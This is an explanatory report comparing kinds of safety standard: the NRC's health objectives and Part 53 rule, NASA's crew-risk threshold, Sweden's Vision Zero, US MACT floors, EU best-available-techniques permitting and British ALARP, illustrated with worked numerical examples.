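After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, the NRC used the health objectives in at least two decisions about what American plants should change. One was whether plants should move used fuel sooner from cooling pools, where it can catch fire if the water drains, to dry steel and concrete casks. The other was whether boiling-water reactors should have filters on the vents that relieve pressure in the containment. In both cases the analysts calculated risks far below the objectives, so even a measure that worked perfectly could save very few statistical lives. The Commission required neither measure, closing the used-fuel question in 2014 and stopping work on a filter rule in 2015.

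The main American response to Fukushima was a 2012 NRC order that plants prepare portable pumps, generators and other means of keeping fuel cool after an extreme event. The NRC based the order on its judgment that these measures were necessary for adequate protection, not on the safety goals. NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned that order, and another on instruments for fuel pools, into a general rule.

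So the objectives served mainly as a reason not to require further improvements. This use can be defended, since safety money is limited, a regulator needs some principled way to refuse an expensive improvement, and a risk well under 0.1% of the background may reasonably be left alone. But the conclusion depends on which harms the objectives cover. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes around Fukushima, and radiation killed nobody promptly. An accident that emptied a region for decades could barely affect the risk measured against either health objective, because evacuated people receive small doses. Filters mainly keep long-lived radioactive material off the land, so they look like poor value when only deaths are counted. The NRC's own staff had recommended filters in 2012, partly for reasons not reflected in the numbers.

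### The attempt to write the goals into a rule

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework suitable for any kind of reactor. The existing frameworks, Parts 50 and 52 of its regulations, contain many detailed requirements designed for large water-cooled plants. The new one, Part 53, was meant to give designers much more choice of safety features.

If applicants no longer had to meet all the detailed requirements, the staff needed another way to ensure that the plant as a whole was just as safe. They chose the health objectives. Their March 2023 draft would have required an applicant to show that the plant's total calculated risk met both objectives, which no NRC regulation had required before.

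In explaining the draft, NRC staff pointed out that the objectives would be one of several safety criteria and would not define adequate protection. They considered the alternatives that critics had proposed:

- *Use only the substitutes.* Core damage frequency does not suit every design, so a rule for all reactors would fill up with figures for particular types. The draft already let applicants use a substitute if they could justify it.
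- *Write new goals.* The existing ones reflect what risks society accepts rather than a level the agency picked, so a replacement would be hard to justify and would delay the rule.
- *Move the objectives into guidance.* The NRC would then need other requirements to fill the gap, and most earlier attempts to devise them had started from the objectives anyway.

Reactor companies and the NRC's expert advisory committee had raised concerns throughout. White, of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which had proposed a different framework, argues that the draft would in effect have forced every applicant to build a detailed probabilistic risk assessment. A rule meant to specify outcomes would thus have prescribed a method, even for a small reactor that the applicant could show to be safe by simpler means.

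The four Commissioners agreed, for different reasons, that the objectives should not be a requirement. Annie Caputo wanted to keep them only as "a gauge of safety significance" and cited earlier NRC decisions not to make them a formal criterion. Christopher Hanson, the chair, thought that making them the only measure of total risk might be needlessly inflexible. David Wright and Bradley Crowell also preferred a broader requirement. In March 2024 the Commission told the staff to remove the objectives and instead require a "comprehensive plant risk metric", a measure that approximates the plant's total risk. Applicants could propose their own metric.

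The revised proposal drew conflicting objections, which NRC (2026) summarizes in its replies to public comments. The Union of Concerned Scientists found the requirement subjective and feared it would be harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, wanted the metric in guidance so that different designs could use different measures. Another commenter argued that no company could realistically develop a metric within a single application, because the existing ones had taken years of research and several layers of approval. Companies would therefore use the health objectives, the commenter argued, which would in effect become a requirement. At least one commenter wanted the health objectives to be a requirement, arguing that health should come before efficiency.

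The agency replied that the objectives were one acceptable approach, that it would issue guidance on others, and that it did not expect the objectives to become a requirement in practice. It would not move the whole metric into guidance, because the new framework depended on some measure of total risk. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had also supported keeping a metric in the rule, provided the NRC did not treat it as the only test of safety.

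The NRC published its final rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), on 30 March, and it took effect on 29 April. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the rule is an optional path alongside Parts 50 and 52. The text in force, in eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires a plant's risk metrics to meet "associated risk performance objectives". The NRC must accept these objectives, which have to be strict enough to keep the plant suitably safe.

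These "objectives" are now closer to limits than to goals as defined here, because an applicant must satisfy them to get a licence. But the regulation contains no figure, so the applicant proposes one and the NRC decides whether to accept it. The NRC's review gives some protection against companies choosing criteria that their designs already meet, though how much depends on how willing the agency is to reject proposals.

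The worry about a de facto requirement also seems reasonable, because a company with investors waiting has good reason to choose a measure that the NRC has already called acceptable. NRC's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide published in August, may add more options. Comments on it closed on 21 September. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that follows a presidential order of May 2025, would let applicants under the older frameworks offer risk-informed alternatives to existing detailed requirements.

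### NASA's threshold and goal

NASA uses both a limit and a goal for the same risk. The space shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, and the agency's outside safety advisers later pressed it to state in advance how much risk to a crew it would accept. NASA responded by setting two levels. The safety threshold is the highest risk it will tolerate when a new system starts to carry people. The safety goal is a stricter level that it wants the system to approach over the years, as engineers learn from flights and correct weaknesses. A spacecraft whose risk falls between the two may fly, but NASA expects its managers to keep looking for improvements.

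For the companies that carry astronauts to the International Space Station, NASA set the threshold at a 1-in-270 chance of losing the crew on a 210-day mission. It estimated the shuttle's risk at the end of the programme at about 1 in 90 per flight. A 1-in-270 risk is thousands of times higher than the NRC's yearly figure for prompt deaths, but astronauts are trained volunteers, while most of a reactor's neighbours have not agreed to the risk.

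Shortly before SpaceX first carried astronauts, in May 2020, NASA estimated the risk at 1 in 276. That is about 2% below the threshold, but the uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than this difference. The estimate depends heavily on how often tiny pieces of debris will pierce a spacecraft. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office had complained that NASA had no consistent way to assess this risk metric.

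Pairing the requirement with a stricter goal gives a reason to keep improving the system after it has passed, but the requirement has more force. A company must meet the contractual requirement before it can carry NASA's astronauts, so it has a strong commercial reason to get from 1 in 250 to 1 in 270. Any pressure to go further must come from NASA's managers, who also have schedules and budgets to keep.

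### Can an unreachable goal guide action?

NASA's goal and the NRC's objectives are levels that engineers can hope to reach. Some safety goals are set at zero, which looks pointless if everyone knows that some accidents will always happen. The philosophers Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson supplied a way to judge such goals in *When is a goal rational?* (2005). People set goals in order to bring about what the goal describes, so they call a goal rational if having it makes its achievement, or at least progress towards it, more likely. They give four criteria:

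1. Precision: people know what they should achieve, to what degree and by when.
2. Evaluability: people can tell how far they have come.
3. Approachability: people can get closer to the goal, even if they can never reach it.
4. Motivation: the goal makes people want to act.

The criteria can conflict. A distant goal may inspire people but give them little idea what to do next, while one that is easy to reach and measure may inspire nobody. A goal can also score well on the criteria without being worth pursuing, because they cover only how well it guides action.

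The Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Critics called this unrealistic and possibly harmful. The Norwegian traffic researcher Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that a country that spent without restraint on preventing road deaths could have more deaths overall, because the money would not be available for other things that keep people alive.

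Sweden's goal of zero road deaths is precise, and the country can count its deaths and get closer to zero each year. Whether the goal gives direction depends on what officials do with it, and in Sweden it changed how they thought about design. Drivers will always make mistakes, so planners asked how a road could keep a mistake from killing someone. A pedestrian hit at 30 km/h usually survives, so that became the appropriate speed where cars and pedestrians mix. On many rural roads, the authorities put cable barriers between opposing lanes to prevent head-on crashes. Planners can derive both measures from the goal without believing that deaths will ever reach zero.

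Officials also set intermediate targets with dates. The first was to halve deaths between 1996 and 2007, to no more than 270 a year. Sweden missed it, with 471 deaths in 2007. Nobody lost a licence or paid a fine as a result, but the failure was public and easy to understand. The government then set a new target of at most 220 deaths in 2020, and there were 204 that year, although the pandemic had reduced traffic. These figures don't show how many lives Vision Zero saved, because road deaths also fell steeply in European countries without such a goal, as cars became safer and enforcement improved.

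In *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?* (2007), Holger Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson defended the Swedish policy against the charge of irrationality. Elvik's point about cost is still valid, but it applies mainly to a goal that officials treat as an absolute command. Sweden could keep the aim of zero while choosing each year which barriers to build with the money it had. American food regulators had no such discretion under the Delaney clause, because it set zero as a limit rather than a goal.

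By the same criteria, the NRC's objectives have become somewhat less useful as goals. They are precise, and analysts can evaluate them, at least by calculation. But estimates indicate that American plants already meet them, so there is nothing left to approach and little to motivate anyone. Sweden replaced its intermediate target when the old one expired, whereas the NRC has kept its figures since 1986, and in 2023 its staff saw no need to revise them. A regulator may reasonably decide that a risk is now low enough, but it is then using the number to decide when to stop reducing the risk, rather than as a goal to strive for.

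### How much does the missing sanction matter?

A goal is most useful when the regulator cannot estimate the risk well. Suppose the best estimate of a plant's risk is 3 in 10 million a year, the objective is 5 in 10 million, and the plausible range runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. If the objective were a limit, the regulator would have to choose which estimate to use, and that choice would decide whether the plant could keep running. With a goal, the regulator can let the plant run while it finds out why the upper end of the range is so high. If the cause is a pump with a poor record, replacing the pump may be worthwhile whichever estimate is right. The analysts also have less reason to understate the risk, since reporting a high estimate will not close the plant.

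The same leniency makes a goal easy to ignore. If the plant's owner neither replaces the pump nor explains why not, the goal itself gives the regulator no power to demand either. Publicity helped in Sweden because everybody can count road deaths. It works less well for a calculated reactor risk, which few outsiders can follow, and a company can always answer that the estimate is uncertain.

When officials take a goal seriously, it can become an unofficial limit. Reviewers need a reason to approve or refuse, and a published number is easier to defend than an opinion. Applicants will aim for whatever number they expect reviewers to use. The goal is then as rigid as a limit but lacks the procedures a limit should have, such as a clear rule on who bears the burden of proof or a way to apply for an exception. The NRC's staff at least proposed openly that the objectives be made binding, so critics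 could contest the change.

A safety goal therefore needs a legal duty that connects it to decisions. The Safe Drinking Water Act, for example, requires EPA to tie its enforceable levels to its health goals. The NRC's 1986 policy statement imposed no comparable duty to reduce each plant's risk towards the health objectives, or to keep reducing it once the plant had met them.

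## How does a best-available-technology standard work?

Under a technology-based standard, the regulator finds out how little pollution the best plants in an industry release, or how safe the best designs are, and requires the others to come close. Unlike a limit or a goal, this doesn't require anyone to estimate how much risk the activity poses, such as how many people the pollution would otherwise kill. But the regulator still has to decide which plants count as the best and how much the others should spend to catch up, and both decisions depend heavily on the exact wording of the law.

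### The best-performer calculation

US law on toxic air pollution contains an unusually mechanical version. It applies to "major sources", meaning plants that can emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several together. For each industry there is a minimum standard that EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards for Major Sources of Toxic Air Pollutants* calls the "MACT floor", after "maximum achievable control technology". The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2014) defines it as follows:

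- In an industry with 30 or more sources, existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12%.
- In a smaller industry, existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the best five.
- A new plant must at least match the best-controlled similar source.

Imagine an industry of 50 plants that release a toxic solvent, and suppose EPA has measurements from all of them. Twelve percent of 50 is six. The six cleanest plants release 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams per tonne of product, so the floor for existing plants is:

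(2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 7) / 6 = 4 grams per tonne

The other 44 plants must cut their emissions to 4 grams, and so must the two among the best six that release 5 and 7. If the 44 previously averaged 30 grams and all plants have the same output, the industry's emissions fall by about 85%. A new plant must meet 2 grams from the start. In practice EPA sets limits somewhat above such averages, because even a very good plant releases more on some days.

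In an industry of only 12 plants, the five cleanest might release 2, 3, 6, 9 and 15 grams. The floor for existing plants is the average of those five, 7 grams, and a new plant again has to meet 2. Five plants are 42% of this industry, so the average includes some mediocre performers. If the 12% rule applied here, the standard for every plant would be based on only the one or two cleanest.

The law also excludes some plants that only recently reached low emissions when EPA calculates the floor for existing plants. Suppose the plant at 2 grams in the larger industry reached that level only a year ago and meets the strictest emission rate the Act recognises. EPA would then leave it out and average the best six of the remaining 49. If the next-cleanest plant releases 8 grams, the floor rises from 4 to 5 grams.

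None of these calculations includes how poisonous the solvent is, how many people live nearby or what the controls cost. The federal appeals court in Washington has held, in an opinion about brick kilns reproduced on FindLaw, that the floors apply "without regard to either costs or the other factors". The court also required the floor to reflect what the best kilns actually emit, even if their emissions are low because of cleaner clay rather than better equipment.

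EPA can consider cost only when deciding whether to set a standard stricter than the floor. It must require the greatest reduction it finds achievable after considering cost, energy use and other environmental effects. In the industry of 50, it might ask whether all existing plants could reach 3 grams, and decide that cutting the last gram to get there would be too expensive.

Regulators can also consider risk at this stage. In *The Risk in Technology-Based Standards*, McCubbin (2006) examined more than 100 air and water regulations and found that EPA does consider the health benefits of a technology, but it uses measures such as the quantity and toxicity of the pollutants, which are much simpler than a full risk assessment. She objects that the agency often does not disclose its toxicity estimates, so neither the public nor the courts can check them.

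### How the European Union agrees on the best techniques

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive covers more than 75,000 large industrial installations and intensive livestock farms, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It has no formula like the American one. Officials, companies and campaigners work out the required performance for each industry in a procedure that the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) revised:

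1. The Commission organises an exchange of information between member states, the industry, environmental groups and the EU's chemicals agency. A technical working group collects data from operating plants and discusses which techniques perform best. This may take up to four years.
2. The group's findings go into a reference document, and a standing forum of states, industry and environmental groups gives an opinion on it.
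3. The Commission adopts the main findings, called "BAT conclusions", as a legal decision, after a vote by the member states.
4. National authorities have four years from publication to bring existing permits into line.

The BAT conclusions usually give a range of emissions, because the same technique performs differently in different plants. A permit has to ensure that emissions do not exceed the top of the range in normal operation, as the European Commission's *Establishing best available techniques (BAT) conclusions* (2021) explains for large combustion plants. The authority writes an emission limit into the permit but may not prescribe a technique, so the operator chooses how to meet the limit.

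Until the revision, many authorities set the permit limit at the lax end of the range. Suppose the range for dust is 20 to 100 milligrams per cubic metre and a plant can reach 40. Under the old rules, a permit could lawfully allow 100. Under the new Article 15(3), the authority must set the strictest limit the plant can achieve by applying the best available techniques. The operator must analyse whether the plant can reach 20. If the operator demonstrates that 40 is the best overall performance the plant can achieve, the limit will be 40.

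As written, this rule is much more demanding, but the operator writes the analysis, knows the plant better than the authorities do and would save money by concluding that 60 is the best it can achieve. The rule's effect will therefore depend on whether the authorities have enough engineers to challenge such a conclusion.

A plant may still get a limit above the range if its location or technical characteristics would make compliance disproportionately expensive compared with the environmental benefit. The authority must publish its reasons and reassess the exception at least every four years.

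The new rule will also take effect slowly. Member states had to transpose the revision by 1 July 2026, but Article 15(3) generally applies to existing plants only when authorities update their permits under BAT conclusions published after that date, with a final deadline of 1 September 2036. The rule could still change. The Commission's 2025 plan to simplify the directive would not change Article 15(3), but a Council of the EU working paper lists it among proposals for further amendments. The Brussels Times' *EU plans to cut red tape on batteries, emissions and data sharing* reports that the member states have since agreed a negotiating position. Talks with the European Parliament come next.

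Large pig and poultry farms get a simpler procedure, because they are numerous and resemble each other. Countries may register farms under general rules instead of writing each one a permit. According to Eunews' *Pigs and poultry* (2026), the Commission adopted common minimum standards for these farms on 8 October 2026, and they will take effect between 2030 and 2032, depending on farm size.

### "Available", "feasible", "state of the art", "as far as possible"

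Safety law uses several similar-sounding phrases to require operators to do their best. The phrases differ in which measures count and in whether an operator may refuse a measure because it costs too much.

The consolidated directive on FAOLEX, a legal database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, defines the best available techniques as the "most effective and advanced stage" of development that is suitable in practice as a basis for permit conditions. A technique counts as available if the industry could use it under economically and technically viable conditions, even if nobody in the country does so yet. A filter that works in Japanese steel mills is therefore available to a Belgian mill, but a laboratory prototype is not. The test applies to the industry as a whole, so a struggling company cannot argue that a technique is unavailable because it can't afford it.

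American workplace safety law uses "feasible" more strictly than the Safe Drinking Water Act, under which EPA takes cost into account. In a 1981 case about cotton dust in textile mills, the Supreme Court read the word as "capable of being done" and held that the workplace safety agency did not have to show that the benefits of its rule exceeded the costs. Lower courts have accepted rules that would close some firms, as long as the industry survives. McCubbin doubts that any agency can apply such words without at least loosely weighing costs against benefits. For example, an official who calls a billion-dollar filter "unavailable" usually means that it exists but is not worth the money.

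ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, uses "state of the art" to mean generally accepted good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. German law distinguishes three levels, which the Federal Constitutional Court explained in its 1978 ruling on the Kalkar reactor. The lowest refers to rules that most practitioners accept. The middle one, usually translated as "state of the art", refers to the front line of technical development. The highest, the "state of science and technology", applies to nuclear plants. The operator must take whatever precautions current science considers necessary, and if nobody can build them yet, the authority must refuse the licence.

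EU law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and a dispute about these words lasted for years. ISO 14971 described an approach in which a manufacturer could stop reducing a risk when further reduction was not reasonably practicable, which allows for cost. In 2012 the European standards bodies reissued the standard with the same main text and new annexes that listed seven points where it fell short of EU law. According to the annexes, "as far as possible" left no room for economic considerations, and manufacturers could not disregard a risk because it was negligible.

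Manufacturers could reasonably reply by citing a recital in the 1993 directive on medical devices, under which the directive's references to reducing risk should take account of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and the binding text contained no such exception.

Taken literally, the binding text also set no point at which a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Suppose a second sensor in an infusion pump costs €300 and prevents one death in 50 million uses, while a third costs another €300 and prevents one death in 5 billion. A manufacturer allowed to weigh cost could leave out the third, but one required to reduce risk as far as possible would have to fit it and then consider a fourth.

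The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices supplied a stopping point, but it concerns patients and not money. Manufacturers must reduce risk as far as possible without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. If the third sensor causes so many false alarms that nurses switch them all off, the manufacturer may leave it out. If it merely makes the pump expensive, the regulation gives no obvious excuse. Cost can still matter indirectly, because manufacturers also have to take account of the state of the art, and a sensor that nobody can afford is unlikely to become accepted good practice. (The EU's AI Act has its own variant for high-risk systems, "as far as technically feasible".)

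| Wording | Where it applies | Which measures count | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "achieved in practice" | US toxic air emissions, new plants | what the best similar plant already does | no |
| "available" | EU industrial emissions | techniques ready for industrial use anywhere | yes, for the industry as a whole |
| "feasible" | US drinking water | best treatment proven in the field | yes |
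| "feasible" | US workplaces | whatever can be done | only if it threatens the industry |
| "state of the art" | medical devices, ISO 14971 | generally accepted good practice | indirectly |
| "as far as possible" | EU medical devices | any measure that does not worsen the balance of benefit and risk | not as a separate excuse |

### Following technology, forcing it and prescribing it

Most technology standards follow existing practice, as the MACT floor does by definition. Another part of the Clean Air Act sets a slightly more ambitious rule for new factories and power plants. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 7411*, EPA must base the standard on the best system of emission reduction that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Courts have let EPA set standards somewhat beyond what ordinary plants achieve today, but it needs evidence that the system works.

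A technology-forcing standard requires performance that nobody can achieve yet. EPA explains that Congress let it set standards for new cars that manufacturers cannot meet today if current information indicates that they will be able to meet them later. In 1970 Congress went further and ordered a 90% cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from cars by the 1975 model year, although no production car was close to that level. Manufacturers protested that they could not comply. Most 1975 models nevertheless had catalytic converters, which could meet looser interim standards, and the full cuts took effect in 1980 and 1981 after several postponements.

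So the law produced the technology, but late. The threat behind such a standard is also hard to carry out. Congress was not going to close the American car industry in 1975, and the manufacturers knew it. Technology forcing probably works best when the regulator can postpone the deadline without abandoning it, and when suppliers outside the regulated industry can profit by solving the problem.

Both kinds of standard normally leave the choice of equipment to the operator. But if a rule prescribes a device, an operator who achieves the same result by other means still breaks the rule. The U.S. Code lets EPA prescribe equipment or working practices for toxic air pollutants only where an emission limit is not feasible.

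Congress used both approaches for coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking and leak toxic gas around their doors. It set numerical limits, including a maximum of 8% leaking doors. It also told EPA to prescribe how operators should clean the doors and, if sodium silicate proved an effective and affordable sealant, to require it. An inspector can easily check whether an operator uses the required sealant. But the operator gets no credit for finding a better one and, unless a numerical limit also applies, complies even if the doors still leak.

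### Do technology standards waste money and freeze technology?

The *Stanford Law Review* published the classic attack on technology standards and their classic defence in the same volume in 1985. In *Reforming Environmental Law*, Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued that these standards waste billions of dollars, discourage invention and ignore differences in local harm. Howard Latin, in *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*, defended uniform standards as rules that an agency with limited information can write and enforce.

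A uniform standard can waste money when some factories can cut pollution for less than others. If one factory can remove a tonne of pollution for $100 and another for $1,000, a standard that makes each remove 10 tonnes costs $11,000. Having the first factory remove all 20 tonnes would cost $2,000. Ackerman and Stewart therefore wanted the government to auction a limited number of pollution permits that companies could trade. The factory with expensive controls would buy permits, and the one with cheap controls would clean up.

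Trading works well if it doesn't matter where the pollution comes from. The US later used it to cut the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain, at a much lower cost than many had predicted. But the case for trading is much weaker for toxic pollutants with local effects, because the second factory's neighbours gain little if it buys permits and keeps releasing a carcinogen.

Uniform standards also handle local differences in harm poorly, because they require the same filter in a desert as beside a school. Latin accepted that perfectly tailored rules would be more efficient, but argued that in practice they would arrive late or never. An agency that tailors its requirements has to estimate the harm at every site, and companies can contest every estimate.

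American experience supports him. McCubbin describes a 1965 law that told states to set safe pollution levels for their interstate waters. Few states did so. Where levels existed, regulators could act against a factory only after showing that it had caused the violation, which they rarely managed to do. Congress therefore switched to technology standards for water in 1972. It did the same for toxic air pollutants in 1990, after a health-based approach had produced very few rules.

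Wendy Wagner extended the defence in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000). She argued that regulators can find out what a filter does far more easily than what dose of a chemical causes cancer, so they can act before scientists agree. She wanted similar standards in other fields, including chemical testing and workplace safety. Her argument about the science is strong, but McCubbin's findings qualify it. An agency that requires more than the best plants already achieve still has to judge how much a cleaner river or safer air is worth.

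The criticism that these standards stop technology from improving has held up better. A factory that finds a way to halve its emissions gives the regulator evidence for a stricter rule. The Clean Air Act requires EPA, when it revises its standards for new plants, to consider any better performance that plants have "achieved in practice", according to the text on GovInfo. A factory that would have to pay for the next filter therefore has a reason to keep quiet about what is possible. A company that sells filters has the opposite incentive, so the effect depends partly on who invents the technology.

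Strict rules for new plants can also keep old ones in use longer. In the industry of 50, an owner who replaces an old plant must meet 2 grams instead of 4, and may decide to repair the old one. Ackerman and William Hassler described a case of this in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). A 1979 EPA rule required new coal-fired power plants to remove a large percentage of their sulphur dioxide, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. New plants therefore needed expensive scrubbers where a change of fuel might have been enough, which gave utilities a reason to keep older, dirtier plants running.

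Regular reviews help only partly. EPA must review its standards for toxic air pollutants at least every eight years, but the appeals court in Washington held in 2013 that the agency need not recalculate the floor when it does. If the best six plants in the industry of 50 improve to an average of 1 gram, the floor does not automatically drop from 4. The EU also aims to review each reference document every eight years. A technique proven just after the data collection closes could therefore take more than a decade to affect an existing plant's permit.

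The EU's evaluation found the directive "not dynamic enough", and in 2024 the EU responded by letting plants test emerging techniques for up to 30 months under looser conditions. Authorities may also give a plant six years instead of four to adapt if it commits to the lower emissions expected from an emerging technique. These changes make innovation less risky for operators but don't require it.

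### No ceiling on the remaining risk

Neither side of this debate disputes the main gap in technology standards, which is that an industry can comply in full and still expose people to any amount of risk. The standard limits emissions per tonne of product, but not the amount produced, the number of plants or the number of people living nearby. Suppose each of the industry's 50 plants makes 100,000 tonnes of product a year and meets the limit of 4 grams per tonne. Each plant then releases 400 kilograms of solvent a year. That may be harmless or deadly, depending on the chemical, the wind and the distance to the nearest houses, none of which regulators considered when they set the limit. If investors then build ten new plants of the same size in one valley, each meeting the stricter limit of 2 grams, the valley receives another 2 tonnes a year, even though every new plant performs as well as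 the best in the country.

The gap is widest where the best available technique is poor. If no plant in an industry has found a way to contain a dangerous gas, even the best performers will leak a lot of it, and the standard will allow every other plant to leak as much. Where techniques are very good, the standard can require expensive reductions in a risk that was already trivial.

Lawmakers have therefore added separate checks. In the US, EPA must assess the remaining risk within eight years of setting a technology standard for major sources of toxic air pollution. In the EU, Article 18 of the directive requires a permit to include additional measures when the best available techniques are not enough to meet a legal standard for air or water quality. This check depends on such a standard, so if a pollutant has none, Article 18 sets no limit on how much of it a plant's neighbours may breathe.

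## What does "as low as reasonably practicable" add to a limit?

British safety law requires an operator who has met a limit to keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost far too much for the reduction in risk it brings. This requirement is called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, applies the same test to both.

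### Three regions of risk

The scheme began with a reactor. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a government taskforce, traces it to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. In 1987 the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE did so in 1988, and in 2001 it extended the scheme to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The scheme divides risks into three regions:

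- In the *unacceptable* region, the risk is too high whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. For workers this region starts at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per year, and for the public at 1 in 10,000.
- In the *tolerable* region, an activity may go ahead if the operator has reduced its risk as low as reasonably practicable.
- In the *broadly acceptable* region, below one in a million per year, the duty still applies but regulators will not normally press for more.

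HSE chose the figures by comparing them with risks people already lived with. In the 1980s, the yearly risk of death in the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining was roughly 1 in 1,000. HSE set the public's figure ten times lower, close to the average risk of dying in a road accident. One in a million was about the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home, which few people worried about. These comparisons show what people put up with, which is not quite the same as what they would accept if asked.

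The British upper limit on risk to the public is roughly a hundred times looser than the Dutch limit for neighbours of hazardous sites. The Dutch limit is about the level at which British regulators stop pressing for further reductions. Britain can set a loose upper limit because it relies mainly on the duty to keep reducing risk below that limit as far as is reasonably practicable.

The duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable is law, but the risk regions and their figures are only HSE policy. An operator whose risk is 1 in 100,000 can therefore still break the law by leaving out a cheap safety improvement.

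### How nuclear regulators use the scheme

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, turns the two boundaries into pairs of numbers that inspectors can compare with a design. The upper number is a Basic Safety Level and the lower one Basic Safety Objective. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles* contain nine such targets, including these:

| Target | Safety level | Safety objective |
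|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to a radiation worker | 20 mSv (legal limit) | 1 mSv |
| Yearly dose to a person off the site | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| Yearly risk that an accident kills a particular person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose. To get from a risk of death to a dose, ONR uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, however small it is. The model puts the added risk of death at 5% per sievert, or 1,000 mSv. The public objective follows from HSE's one in a million:

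1/1,000,000 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sievert = 0.02 mSv per year

The legal limit for workers also fits HSE's scheme, since 20 mSv corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000. But the workers' objective of 1 mSv corresponds to a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times HSE's "broadly acceptable" figure. Some of these objectives depend on what the industry can achieve as well as on risk. Fingleton reports that the regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses had fallen, although its risk estimates had hardly changed.

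Only two of the upper levels are legal limits. If a plant exceeds one of the others, it may keep running only if nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk quickly. Otherwise ONR will consider shutting the plant down.

ONR uses the safety objective to decide when its own inspectors should stop spending time on a risk. Operators must still make any further reasonably practicable improvements after reaching the objective, and they may stop before reaching it if every remaining improvement would cost too much. It therefore differs from a goal like Sweden's zero road deaths, which officials keep trying to approach.

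### The test from a coal mine

The Court of Appeal interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road gave way. The court had to decide whether making the road secure had been reasonably practicable. HSE bases its guidance on two passages from the judgment. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

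The operator has to prove the disproportion, and showing that a measure costs more than it is worth is not enough. HSE describes this as a bias on the side of safety that also partly compensates for imprecise estimates.

The operator may count the costs of installing and running the measure, and any production lost while fitting it, but must subtract any savings from it. The operator's ability to pay does not count, because HSE wants the same standard for rich and poor firms. Moving a risk elsewhere does not count as reducing it. If a fan blows toxic fumes out of a workshop into the street, the employer must subtract the added risk to passers-by from the benefit to the workers.

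ONR calls this kind of duty "goal-based" because, unlike a fixed dose limit or a prescribed procedure, it lets the operator choose how to meet it. The duty is still legally binding, which a goal in this report's sense is not.

### A worked case

Suppose ten people work in a control room beside a chemical plant. An explosion would kill all of them, and engineers expect one every 10,000 years. Each worker's yearly risk from it is then 1 in 10,000, which is inside the tolerable region. Strengthening the building would cost £200,000 and cut the risk by 90% for the plant's remaining 25 years. The expected number of deaths averted is:

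10 × 1/10,000 × 0.9 × 25 = 0.0225

To compare this with the cost, the company needs a money value for a death averted. Fingleton compares the cost of protecting bats from a new railway with the Treasury's value of a human life, and his figures imply that the latter is about £1.8 million. Such values rest on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of a million people would pay £1.80 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay £1.8 million to avert one expected death. The benefit of the stronger building is therefore:

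0.0225 × £1,800,000 = £40,500

Strengthening the building would cost about five times its benefit, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company must still do the work unless a factor of five counts as "gross disproportion".

HSE has no formula for the factor but believes it should rise with the risk. Fingleton reports that, in practice, nuclear companies must spend up to ten times the benefit at the safety level but only an amount equal to the benefit at the safety objective. Nobody has fixed how the factor should fall in between. Suppose the chemical company applies these nuclear figures at HSE's boundaries of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. If the factor drops by the same amount each time the risk becomes ten times smaller (10, 7, 4, 1), it is 7 for the control room and the company must spend up to £283,500. If it drops by the same proportion each time (10, 4.6,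 2.2, 1), the company must spend only up to about £188,000. Both methods are reasonable readings of the practice, but only the first requires the stronger building.

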